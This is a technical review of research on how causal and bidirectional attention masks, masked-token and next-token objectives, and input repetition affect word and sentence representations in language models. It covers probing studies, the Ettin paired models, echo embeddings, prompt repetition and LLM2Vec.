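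The comparison with the left-to-right model is less controlled, because the translation encoder differs from it in both mask and task. Still, the masked model loses much of the information about the current word in its lower layers without a causal mask, so the loss doesn't require one. The need to predict the next word is enough to explain what happens at the top of the left-to-right model. Testing this explanation fully would also require a model with a causal mask and a different task, which the study did not include.

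An experiment by Voita and colleagues shows that a side effect of training can look like a consequence of the objective. To measure a word's influence at a given layer, they stopped the other words from attending to it there and recorded how much their hidden states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the left-to-right model and at the first layer of the translation encoder, but they weren't the most influential words in the lower layers of the masked model. The researchers suspected that random replacements in the masked model's input had trained it not to rely on a word before comparing it with the context. When they retrained the other two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, keeping the original attention masks and objectives, the extreme influence disappeared.

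### Current models recover some of the word

Models with dozens of layers follow a somewhat different pattern from the six-layer one. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of several current models to identify the input token from its hidden state. The probe converts the hidden state into a new vector and picks the token whose embedding is closest to that vector in direction.

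In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both left-to-right models, the probe was very accurate in the early layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Its accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the top. The final fall agrees with the 2019 result, but the recovery does not, since the earlier left-to-right model lost information about the word throughout. A left-to-right model can evidently make a word's identity easier to read again after a dip, so this pattern is not unique to masked language modelling.

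The two studies measured different things, however. A probe learns from labels, so it can find a direction that k-means would miss because it hardly affects the distances between vectors. A probe's accuracy can also rise without any new information about the word, if a layer rearranges the vector so that a linear classifier can use what was already there. Both descriptions could therefore be true of the same model. The newer study also has no masked model trained on the same data, so it does not test the 2019 comparison between objectives. It mainly corrects the idea that a left-to-right model steadily discards the current word from layer to layer.

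Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in KaLM, a model for producing text vectors that uses Gemma 3's design without the causal mask, so the dip evidently doesn't require a causal mask when the model runs. But KaLM is built on a left-to-right model, and the dip may come from that model.

The same study tested how well each layer captures meaning, using groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third sentence. Failures were most common around the middle layers, where the exact word was hardest to recover. Scores on several standard tests of text vectors also dipped there and improved only in later layers. A researcher who takes vectors from the middle of a model because they contain less information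 about the exact word may therefore get less information about its meaning too.

### Paired models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters

The 2019 models were small and learned from single sentences. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of matched models called Ettin, with a bidirectional and a left-to-right model at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models at each size differ only in their attention mask and training objective. Most of the models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

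The researchers then trained each finished model further, usually on 50 billion tokens, with the mask and a version of the objective used for the other model. The table gives the results for the two largest sizes. In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the retrieval test, it looks for passages that answer a search query. The last two columns show averages over ten tasks that Weller and colleagues class as generative, such as choosing the best continuation of a text or answering trivia questions.

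| Training | MNLI, 400M | MNLI, 1B | Retrieval, 400M | Retrieval, 1B | Generative, 400M | Generative, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Left-to-right | 88.2 | 89.9 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| Left-to-right, then bidirectional | 87.6 | 89.0 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| Bidirectional, then left-to-right | 89.4 | 90.5 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 49.1 | 52.2 |

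The 400-million-parameter bidirectional model beat the 1-billion-parameter left-to-right one on MNLI, 91.3 to 89.9. On the generative tasks, the smaller left-to-right model beat the larger bidirectional one, 53.1 to 50.7. But the larger models were at a disadvantage in both comparisons, because Weller and colleagues lacked computing time and trained them on only a third as many tokens as the other models.

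The MNLI result doesn't depend on unequal training. The bidirectional model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, a point more than the left-to-right model with 400 million, and both had the full amount of training. The generative result is less secure, because a left-to-right model outscored the next larger bidirectional model only where the larger model had less training. Comparing models of the same size is safer, and the left-to-right models had the higher generative average at all six sizes.

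That average also depends on how the bidirectional models produce their answers. They generated them by filling in placeholders at the end of the text, which their training had not prepared them for. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter bidirectional model still scored higher than its left-to-right counterpart, 35.6 to 33.6. It scored far lower on trivia recall, 6.4 to 18.3.

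Retrieval and MNLI both favour bidirectional models, but further training with the other objective helped left-to-right models much more in retrieval. Removing their causal mask and training them to predict hidden tokens closed most of the retrieval gap with their bidirectional partners, and almost all of it at 1 billion parameters. On MNLI, the same change barely helped, and it lowered the score at the two largest sizes.

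The last row of the table shows a more surprising result. On MNLI, models that switched from bidirectional to left-to-right training beat those that switched the other way at all six sizes. The order would be reversed if the most recent mask mattered most. The original training, which was about forty times as long as the later training at most sizes, apparently had effects that changing the mask and objective did not undo. In harder tests of the 1-billion-parameter models, the one that switched to left-to-right training beat the ordinary left-to-right model on multiple-choice computer science questions, 37.0 to 27.0, but scored only 18.9 against 32.0 on arithmetic word problems.

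### Next-token training as preparation for a bidirectional model

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues reached a more favourable view of such a switch. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens. Some models learned to restore hidden tokens with no attention mask, some learned to predict the next token under a causal mask, and some began with next-token prediction and then switched to restoring hidden tokens. For the final tests, the researchers fine-tuned every model without an attention mask. The scores therefore compare the lasting effects of the different kinds of training in models that could all use context on both sides of a token when tested.

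Masked language modelling generally performed better than next-token training. Its advantage was largest in question answering, on SQuAD and similar tests, and was also clear in classifying whole texts. In retrieval, the gap narrowed as the models grew. Next-token training did equally well at labelling individual words, for example as parts of names, and did clearly better at 610 million parameters.

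This last result may be because the causal mask was removed before fine-tuning, which could then teach the model to use later words. A causal mask limits the context most in tasks like this one, where the classifier reads the hidden state at each word. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also suggest that recognising a name takes less context than answering a question, though they did not test this.

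Next-token training outperformed masked training in text classification and question answering for roughly the first 24 billion tokens, and in retrieval for roughly the first 47 billion. A likely reason is that the masked models in this comparison learned from only 40% of the tokens. Given the same total amount of training, models that spent the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masked-token prediction beat models trained only on masked-token prediction.

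The researchers also gave finished models of both kinds the same further training to predict hidden tokens. The model that had started with next-token prediction was then clearly ahead in text classification, still ahead in labelling words, and had caught up in question answering and retrieval. This seems to contradict Ettin, where the left-to-right models stayed behind after the same kind of switch.

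The two studies used almost the same amount of further training, so that does not explain their disagreement. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used up to 22,000 steps of about 2.4 million tokens, or 52 billion in all, and Ettin used 50 billion. Their initial training differed much more, with 100 billion tokens for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and up to 2 trillion for Ettin. Weller and colleagues argue that next-token prediction benefits from its many predictions per text when training data is limited, and that this advantage disappears with longer training. The studies also switched objectives differently, as Ettin's converted models predicted each hidden token from the position before it, which resembles next-token prediction more than BERT's method does.

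Temporarily switching to left-to-right training can also help a bidirectional model. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted bidirectional models to medical texts. One group predicted hidden tokens throughout. The other predicted the next token under a causal mask for most of the training, then returned to predicting hidden tokens without the causal mask. In French, the smaller model averaged 61.6 on eight tasks with the detour and 58.9 without it. The gains in English were under one point.

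The benefit came from changes in the lower layers. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze the lowest eight of the model's 22 layers during the detour, the score dropped to 59.3, close to the result with no detour. Freezing the next seven layers instead left it at 61.2. They attribute the gain to the larger number of predictions, but the detour also changed the mask, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the mask.

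### Changing only the mask

None of these comparisons varies the attention mask alone. The translation encoder and the 2019 masked model use the same attention mask but are trained on different tasks, and the later studies change both the mask and the objective. Two other studies keep the objective fixed.

In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) trained models to restore hidden tokens, some with a causal mask and others without. A causal mask normally prevents a model from using the words after a gap to fill it, so the researchers moved the hidden tokens to the end of the text, together with the vectors that mark their original positions. If "of" is hidden in "the bank of the river", the model receives "the bank the river", followed by a placeholder marked as the third word. The placeholder can then attend to all four visible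 words even under a causal mask, but the hidden state at "bank" still can't draw on "river".

The table compares these two models with an ordinary left-to-right model trained on the same texts. The fine-tuning results are average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks, with each model keeping the mask it was trained with. In the missing-word test, the models chose among 32 candidates. The left-to-right model chose by scoring the complete text with each candidate in place.

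| Objective | Attention mask | Fine-tuning, 125M | Fine-tuning, 355M | Missing word, 125M | Missing word, 355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | causal | 83.6 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| Hidden tokens | causal | 82.7 | 85.2 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| Hidden tokens | none | 84.4 | 88.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the attention mask. Removing it raised fine-tuning accuracy by 1.7 points in the smaller model and 2.8 in the larger one, and accuracy on the missing word by about 1.5 points. The first two rows differ only in the objective, and switching to hidden tokens brought no consistent gain. In these models, then, training to restore hidden tokens consistently helped only when the mask was also removed. However, the two objectives did not involve equal numbers of training predictions, because only 15% of the tokens were hidden.

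The left-to-right mask lowered some scores even though the answer was read from the end of the text. In fine-tuning, the classifier read a special token at the end, and the placeholder for the missing word was also there. Both positions could draw on the whole text with or without the mask. The lower scores must therefore come from the hidden states of the earlier words, or from what the model learned while those states were restricted. In the larger model, the biggest difference was in judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, where it scored 84.6 with the mask and 89.7 without it. This may be because the mask prevents hidden states in the first sentence from reflecting anything in the second. However, the smaller models scored exactly the same with and without the mask on another task with pairs of sentences.

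The mask also has to match between training and use. When Artetxe and colleagues removed it from the smaller left-to-right model only for fine-tuning, the model's average fell from 83.6 to 75.9. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed it from all their models for fine-tuning, so they may have underestimated how well the ones trained only on next-token prediction can perform.

Ewer and colleagues also trained their bidirectional next-token models, which reprocess the text for every new token, on ordinary web text. Removing the mask lowered perplexity from 110.5 to 104.6 and errors on a short test of what pronouns refer to from 44% to 39%. Perplexities above 100 indicate very weak models, and the researchers couldn't try large ones because reprocessing takes so much computation.

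Artetxe and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a stronger model trained with an unmasked beginning of varying length. When it predicted the last fifth of each document, letting all the earlier words attend to one another lowered its perplexity only from 20.29 to 20.16. An ordinary left-to-right model of the same size did better, at 19.99. The researchers attribute its lead to training on more predictions, since the other model made none within the unmasked part of its training texts.

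## Repeating the text so that early words can see later ones

Researchers can test how the lack of later context affects a finished left-to-right model by giving it the same text twice in a row and reading the hidden states of the second copy. Every word in the second copy comes after a complete copy of the text, while the weights and the causal mask stay the same. Comparing the model with one trained without the mask cannot isolate this effect, because the two models learn different weights.

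### What the second copy can draw on

With "the bank of the river", the input becomes "the bank of the river the bank of the river". Four of its ten positions show the effect:

| Position | Token | Tokens it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | first "bank" | the bank |
| 5 | first "river" | the bank of the river |
| 7 | second "bank" | the bank of the river the bank |
| 10 | second "river" | the bank of the river the bank of the river |

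The second "bank", which still gets no information from the words to its right, has access to "river" because that word now also occurs to its left.

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, describe the attention weights of the doubled text as a matrix of blocks:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11}&0\\A_{21}&A_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

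Each block has one row and one column for each token of the original text. $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$ hold the weights within each copy, and the causal mask sets everything above their diagonals to zero. $A_{21}$ holds the weights that tokens in the second copy give to tokens in the first, and the mask sets none of these to zero.

The earlier bound on what a hidden state can hold about a word's sense still applies, but the text up to the second "bank" now includes "river". The bound therefore no longer prevents the hidden state at that word from encoding its sense, though the model may not encode it. The first copy serves as a baseline because its hidden states are the same as if the text had occurred only once.

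Even when the text is repeated, a left-to-right model differs from BERT. "Bank" in the second copy can attend to "of" in the first, but the model computed the hidden state at that "of" without access to "river". In BERT, the hidden state at "of" can reflect "river" from the first layer on.

### Word senses in Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tried this on the Word-in-Context test. For each pair of sentences, they took Llama 2's hidden states at the two occurrences of the word they shared and computed their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They counted any similarity above a threshold as "same sense". They set the threshold for each layer on 638 pairs and measured accuracy on another 1,400.

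They compared four vectors. The first came from the word in its original sentence, and the second from the word in the repeated copy. For the third, they gave Llama 2 a prompt that quoted the sentence and ended with "'bank' means in one word:", and took the hidden state at the final colon. The fourth was BERT-large's vector for the word. The table gives accuracy in percent at each vector's best layer.

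| Vector | All | Nouns | Verbs | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, word in place | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2, repeated word | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 8 of 32 |
| Llama 2, end of the prompt | 72.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 21 of 32 |
| BERT-large, word in place | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 22 of 24 |

Repetition raised accuracy by 4.5 points, or 63 of the 1,400 pairs, and closed more than half of the gap with BERT. On nouns, the repeated word did slightly better than BERT, and the remaining gap is all on verbs.

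Repeating the text raised Llama 2's scores by 6.9 points on verbs and 5.9 on nouns, which only narrowed the gap between them from 8.1 points to 7.1. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's trouble with verbs to a lack of earlier context, but if that were the main cause, repetition should have brought verbs close to nouns. Something else must make verbs harder for Llama 2, because BERT does at least as well on verbs as on nouns.

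The prompt did even better with only one copy of the sentence. The hidden state at the colon comes after the whole sentence and a second mention of the word, just before the model names the meaning. Llama 2 can evidently work out more about the word's sense than its hidden state at the word shows, even when the sentence is repeated.

The layers that worked best are consistent with the earlier finding that left-to-right models represent the current word less clearly in their top layers, where they predict the next one. This is relevant to a study by Duan, Shang and colleagues (2025), *Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training*, which appears to contradict Liu and colleagues. The study tested Chinese versions of Llama 2 and Falcon along with two Chinese models, Qwen and Baichuan. Each question gave four sentences containing the same word, and the task was to find the one where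 it had a different meaning. In one question, *zhongxue* means "middle school" in three sentences and "Chinese learning" in the fourth. Reading the word from its last copy lowered the scores, and the researchers concluded that plain repetition doesn't help with individual words.

Duan and colleagues, however, took the vectors from the final layer. In a repeated text the next word is easy to predict, so the final hidden state at the second "bank" may mostly encode the next word, "of". Liu and colleagues' result at layer 8 is therefore compatible with a loss in the top layers. The two studies also differ in language and test, so only running Duan and colleagues' test at lower layers could settle the matter. As a remedy, Duan and colleagues added the hidden states of later tokens, weighted by attention, to the word's vector. This raised the scores well above those of the original vectors, but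 we can no longer tell from the sum what the model encodes at the word itself.

Models can also be fine-tuned to use the second copy. Kukić and colleagues trained seven left-to-right models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, to label each word of a text, for example as part of a name or as a dish that a restaurant reviewer liked. The first repetition improved results the most. With four repetitions, Mistral 7B averaged 83.8 on the four datasets, compared with 78.5 for the much smaller RoBERTa. A Qwen3 model cut down to about RoBERTa's size performed about as well as RoBERTa when it was given repeated text.

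### Vectors for whole sentences

Search engines and similar systems often represent a whole text by one vector and compare texts by the similarity of their vectors. A common method averages the hidden states of all the tokens. In a left-to-right model, this average includes early hidden states that reflect nothing of what follows. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate the problem with three sentences:

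- She loves summer but dislikes the heat.
- She loves summer for the warm evenings.
- Summer is her favorite but not the temp.

The first and third sentences mean nearly the same thing, but the first and second start with the same words and so have identical hidden states for those words. This makes the average hidden states of the first and second sentences more similar than their meanings are.

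Springer and colleagues' remedy, echo embeddings, gives the model the sentence twice, in a prompt such as "Rewrite the sentence: [sentence] rewritten sentence: [sentence]". They average the hidden states of the second copy only. They ask for a rewrite to encourage the model to use the first copy.

One experiment tested whether later words affect the vectors of earlier ones. GPT-4 wrote groups of three sentences with the same first half. The second sentence ended with a paraphrase of the first one's ending, and the third ended very differently. Mistral 7B's hidden states were then averaged over the shared first half only. When the model reads each sentence once, all three averages are identical. When each sentence was repeated and the average was taken from the second copy, the first sentence's average was usually closer to the second's than to the third's. The three first halves had the same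 words, so the difference had to come from the rest of the sentence.

A second test measured whether this helps when the average covers the whole sentence. The task was to pick which of two candidates was closer in meaning to a given sentence. In some groups the candidates differed only in their second half, and in others only in their first half. Echo embeddings did well in both cases. Ordinary averages did well when the difference came early but poorly when it came late, as expected if the problem is that early words lack later context.

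The same pattern appeared in real sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Single-copy vectors overestimated similarity more when the first halves of the sentences were similar than when the second halves were. Echo embeddings showed no such difference. Two of the datasets, one of them very small, did not follow the pattern.

An alternative to repeating the text is to use the last token's hidden state as the embedding, since it can already draw on the whole text. On the sentences that differed late, this did nearly as well as echo embeddings. But when Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of every sentence, its accuracy collapsed, while that of echo embeddings held up. The last hidden state is not necessarily a good summary of the text, because it has to predict the next token and so depends heavily on the most recent ones.

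On a selection from MTEB, a large collection of tests for text vectors, Mistral 7B scored as follows without further training:

| Vector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Last token, one copy | 32.5 |
| Last token, second copy | 36.6 |
| Average over the tokens, one copy | 45.9 |
| Average over the tokens, second copy | 55.1 |
| Last token of a prompt that asks for a one-word summary | 55.0 |

Repetition raised the average by more than nine points. The largest gain was in judging sentence similarity, from 57.0 to 72.4. Springer and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across tasks and models. However, the smaller Llama 2 improved overall but lost about two points each in retrieval and in classifying pairs of texts.

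The summary prompt did as well as echo embeddings, although it contained the text only once. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model already had most of the information, and the prompt brought it to the position where the researchers read it. The summary prompt's scores varied with its exact wording much more than the scores of echo embeddings did.

Most of the advantage of repeating the text disappears with contrastive training, which moves the vectors of similar texts together and those of different texts apart. After the same training, the last token's vector scored 64.0 with one copy of the text and 64.7 with two. The average over all tokens improved more, from 63.0 to 64.2.

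The last token could draw on the whole text in both cases, so it is odd that it gained at all. Springer and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that the last token may depend on the hidden states of earlier words, which still lack later context, or that training may start from a worse point with one copy. The first suggestion fits the earlier experiment in which training with a causal mask lowered scores even though the classifier read a token at the end.

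### Repeating the prompt

If the lack of later context in early hidden states is a handicap, repeating the prompt should also improve a model's answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all available in early 2025. They compared inputs containing the prompt once with inputs containing it twice, and asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning. Seven benchmarks, three of them in two versions, gave 70 combinations of model and test.

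Repetition brought a statistically significant improvement in 47 of the 70 cases and a significant loss in none. The researchers used a lenient threshold. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at that threshold, but they would be split between gains and losses.

On multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. In that order, a model given a single copy has to process the options before it reaches the question. The researchers created two of the benchmarks themselves to show the method at its best. In one, the model reads 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right with one copy and 97% with two. With one copy, the model processes all the names before it reaches the question. With two, it can process each name again after reading the question. These two benchmarks account for at most 14 of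 the 47 improvements, so at least 33 came from the 56 tests on standard benchmarks.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with five improvements, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that such reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. The reasoning text also comes after the whole prompt, so its hidden states can combine information from any part of the prompt.

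Repeating the prompt doubles the number of stored keys and values and, because attention compares every pair of positions, quadruples the work of attention over the prompt. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes an approach for text vectors that needs less computation. Like *Causal2Vec*, it puts a summary of the text at the beginning. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeat only the tokens with the highest next-token loss, which are the hardest for the model to predict. They reason that these tokens contain information that the surrounding words don't already supply. A small added network estimates each token's loss from a middle layer, and the selected tokens go after the prompt, introduced by "Pay attention to these key tokens".

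The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The first column of scores shows the average across seven tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects.

| What follows the prompt | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| The whole prompt again | 68.5 | 60.3 |
| The 15% of tokens that are hardest to predict | 68.3 | 63.2 |
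| A summary written by the model | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| The whole prompt again, with the first copy then deleted from memory | 64.4 | 60.3 |

Selective repetition kept most of the gain while using 59.4% of the stored keys and values and 79.0% of the computation of full repetition. The gain is small, though, and full repetition lowered the MMLU score, as it also did for Gemma 4 (from 74.0 to 72.9). Repetition therefore helps less reliably than the 47 wins without a loss suggest, at least in small models.

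In the last row of the table, deleting the first copy lowered the average below the score with no repetition. This suggests that the second copy does not contain everything useful, since the deletion should otherwise have done little harm. But part of the drop may come from the deletion itself, because models do not normally train with keys and values missing from the beginning of a text.

### Later context, added computation and copying

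Besides changing the context available to each word, doubling the text gives the model twice as many positions at which to compute. The extra positions can hold additional intermediate results, but they don't add sequential steps, because a 32-layer model still has 32 layers.

Leviathan and colleagues controlled for length by adding full stops until the prompt was as long as the doubled version. This did not improve accuracy, so the extra length alone does not explain their results. The control may not work as well for newer models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that recent large models use the positions of irrelevant added tokens for computations specific to the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that such tokens can raise accuracy and that some kinds help more than others, so adding full stops is only one possible test of extra computation.

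Widjaja and colleagues' comparison is closer to what we need because it adds only words from the prompt. Repeating the hard tokens helped much more than repeating randomly chosen or easily predicted ones, so the benefit depends on which text the model rereads as well as how much.

Kukić and colleagues found that most of their models improved further with a second repetition and sometimes a fourth, although no new words become visible after the first. They attribute this to greater processing capacity. But later copies can also attend to hidden states computed with more context. The only earlier "of" available to the second "bank" was processed without access to "river", whereas the third "bank" can also attend to the second "of", which had that access. Later copies are therefore closer to a bidirectional model in this respect too, and the improvement could come from either the extra processing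 or the added context in the hidden states.

Springer and colleagues' test of the shared first half avoids the problem of length, because the model reads every sentence twice and the comparison is between different endings. It shows that later words influence the second copy's early hidden states, but not that this influence produces the gains on MTEB. For the fine-tuned vectors, they also considered the computation used in training. Echo embeddings scored higher after 280 of 720 steps than single-copy vectors did after all 720, even though each echo step takes about twice the computation. They did not match the computation used per text after training.

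The strongest evidence about how repetition affects answers comes from *Lost in the Prompt Order*, which found that left-to-right models did worse when a passage came after the question and options. Repeating the options after the passage raised average accuracy across 21 models from 54.5% to 62.8%, closing more than half of the gap with the passage-first order. The study also used activation patching to replace the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers with those from a run that had the passage first. Accuracy rose to 60.5%, so hidden states that reflect the passage help even without repeated text or a longer prompt.

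The opposite intervention is harder to interpret, because blocking attention in a trained model evidently does damage besides removing information. When the passage came first and the researchers blocked attention from the options to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% that the models reach when the passage comes last, even though the options cannot draw on the passage in that order either.

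Another concern is that when a word has occurred before, a left-to-right model can look up what followed it and predict the same continuation. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that researchers who trace repetitive output to the trained network propose copying circuits as the mechanism. At the second "bank", such a circuit could predict "of" as the next word without representing a riverbank. Copying might even raise scores on Word-in-Context, because a word's neighbours often differ between its senses.

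Copying exact words does not easily explain some of the results. In Springer and colleagues' test, the shared first halves became more similar when the endings were paraphrases, though the paraphrases may have shared some words with the original endings. A summary also gave Qwen more than half the benefit of full repetition. For Llama 2, Liu and colleagues took hidden states from the word just before the repeated target, where the model predicts the target. Accuracy there rose towards the top layers, while accuracy at the repeated word peaked at layer 8. The gain at the repeated word therefore appears well below the layers where prediction is strongest, although copying circuits may already be active in those lower layers.

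Liu and colleagues did not control for length or copying, so either could explain their 4.5-point gain. One useful control would repeat only the words up to the ambiguous one, as in "the bank the bank of the river". The second "bank" would have extra positions before it and an earlier occurrence to copy from, but it still could not see "river". Another control would replace the first copy with a paraphrase, which supplies the sense but not the exact words. Separate results for cases where the deciding words come before the target would also help, since later context should add little there.

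## Removing the mask from a trained left-to-right model

Repeating a text lets early words use information from later ones while the causal mask stays in place. With access to the model's weights, one can also remove the mask by replacing the minus infinities in $M$ with zeros. This adds no parameters, doesn't lengthen the text, and gives the hidden state at "bank" access to "river" from the first layer on, as in BERT. However, the model was trained with the mask in place, so its weights were learned without any position receiving information from its right.

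### Why the weights need further training

In the earlier worked example, the score of "bank" with "of" was 1.39. Under a causal mask, this score affects neither the output nor the loss, so training does not optimize it. It still has a value because the same matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the scores for earlier and later tokens. When the mask is removed, "of" takes half of the attention weight and the output for "bank" drops from 5 to 3. The next layer then receives a vector unlike those it received in training, and the discrepancy can grow from layer to layer.

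Removing the mask from a trained left-to-right model can substantially reduce its performance. When Artetxe and colleagues removed the mask from a small model only for fine-tuning, its average score fell by 7.7 points, even though fine-tuning gave the weights some chance to adapt.

The unmasked model needs further training on a task whose answer is missing from the input. More next-token training would not repair it, because each position could attend to the next token and copy it.

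### The LLM2Vec recipe

BehnamGhader and colleagues published the best-known solution, LLM2Vec, in 2024. According to Feng and colleagues, it first removes the causal mask, then trains the model on masked next-token prediction, a variant of masked language modelling.

LLM2Vec predicts a hidden token from the hidden state at the position before it, whereas BERT uses the hidden state at the token's own position. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text with some tokens hidden, the loss for a hidden token $x_t$ is $-\log P(x_t\mid\tilde{x})$, where the output layer computes the probability from the hidden state at $t-1$. With "of" hidden in "the bank of the river", the model predicts "of" from the hidden state at "bank", which can now depend on "river". Each position therefore still predicts the token that follows it, as it did before. Ettin made the same kind of switch with its left-to-right models.

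The last step is contrastive training. It compares a text $q$ with a matching text $p^+$ and several others $p^-$, using the loss

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{p^-}e^{[s(q,p^-)-s(q,p^+)]/\tau}\Bigr),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two text vectors and $\tau$ is a small constant, often 0.05. Suppose that $q$ has a similarity of 0.8 with the matching text and 0.6 with a single wrong one. The difference of 0.2, divided by 0.05, is 4, so the loss is only $\log(1+e^{-4})\approx 0.018$. If the two similarities change places, it is $\log(1+e^{4})\approx 4.018$.

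In the supervised version, people or existing datasets supply the matching pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The unsupervised version, SimCSE, runs the same sentence through the model twice, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and treats the two resulting vectors as a match.

BehnamGhader and colleagues thought that masked prediction was enough for word-level tasks, since it improved part-of-speech tagging and name recognition. They added contrastive training to get better vectors for whole sentences.

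### What each step does to word meaning

Feng and colleagues tested this division of labour on word meaning, using the LLM2Vec versions of Llama 2 7B and of Sheared-Llama, a cut-down Llama with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the unmodified model, the model after masked prediction training with the attention mask removed, and the model after either kind of contrastive training. They used both sizes of BERT as baselines. For each model, they trained a small neural network as a probe on the word's last-layer hidden state, averaged over the word's tokens if there were several.

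The first of their five tasks reuses Klafka and Ettinger's five-word sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". The table shows how accurately, in percent, a probe at each word recovers whether the subject or the object is animate. All rows except BERT's are for Sheared-Llama.

| Property and model | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: unmodified | 54.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
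| Subject: no mask, masked prediction | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
| Subject: then supervised contrastive training | 98.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Subject: BERT-large | 96.7 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 93.9 |
| Object: unmodified | 53.9 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Object: no mask, masked prediction | 85.0 | 87.7 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Object: then supervised contrastive training | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
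| Object: BERT-large | 93.2 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 |

Without the mask, the opening "The" carries information about a noun four words later. But the last word carries much less information about the subject, with the score falling from 94.3% to 76.6%. In Llama 2, the corresponding drop is from 96.2% to 89.7%. Contrastive training raises the scores in both directions to nearly 100%, and the unsupervised version does nearly as well as the supervised one.

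Feng and colleagues conclude that bidirectional attention weakens the use of earlier context. But the contrastively trained models also have no attention mask and don't show this loss, so removing the mask cannot be enough to cause it. The training task remains a possible cause, because the study has no model trained on masked prediction with the attention mask still in place. In the second row of the table, accuracy falls steadily with distance from the subject, and in the sixth it falls with distance from the object. That would make sense if masked prediction trains each position to encode mainly what helps predict the next token, which often depends on nearby words. The information may also survive in lower layers, which the study did not probe.

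Contrastive training probably helps because LLM2Vec averages the hidden states of all tokens to form the text's vector. Since every position contributes to the average, training pushes each one to encode information about the whole sentence. If the vector at "The" encodes whether the final noun is animate, it is more useful for comparing sentences but hardly a better representation of the word "the".

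The other tasks concern the word whose vector the probe reads. The two verb tasks are telicity, which is whether an event has a natural end point ("build a house") or not ("swim in lake"), and duration, which is whether it lasts ("run fast away") or is over at once ("hit the ball"); the examples are from Feng and colleagues. In two more tasks, the probe predicts people's ratings of how concrete the word is and how strongly it is associated with 11 kinds of sensory or bodily experience. The last task is Word-in-Context, and the probe's only input here is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The columns for the ratings give correlations, and the others give accuracy in percent.

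| Model | Telicity | Duration | Concreteness | Senses | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.9 | 91.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 61.8 |
| BERT-large | 82.4 | 90.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 67.9 |
| Sheared-Llama, unmodified | 82.4 | 90.7 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 57.5 |
| No mask, masked prediction | 76.5 | 87.5 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 51.8 |
| Then unsupervised contrastive | 82.8 | 91.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 62.9 |
| Then supervised contrastive | 82.7 | 92.0 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 65.0 |
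| Llama 2, unmodified | 83.9 | 90.9 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 53.6 |
| No mask, masked prediction | 73.2 | 86.0 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 58.2 |
| Then unsupervised contrastive | 85.3 | 93.1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 60.0 |
| Then supervised contrastive | 85.3 | 93.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 61.8 |

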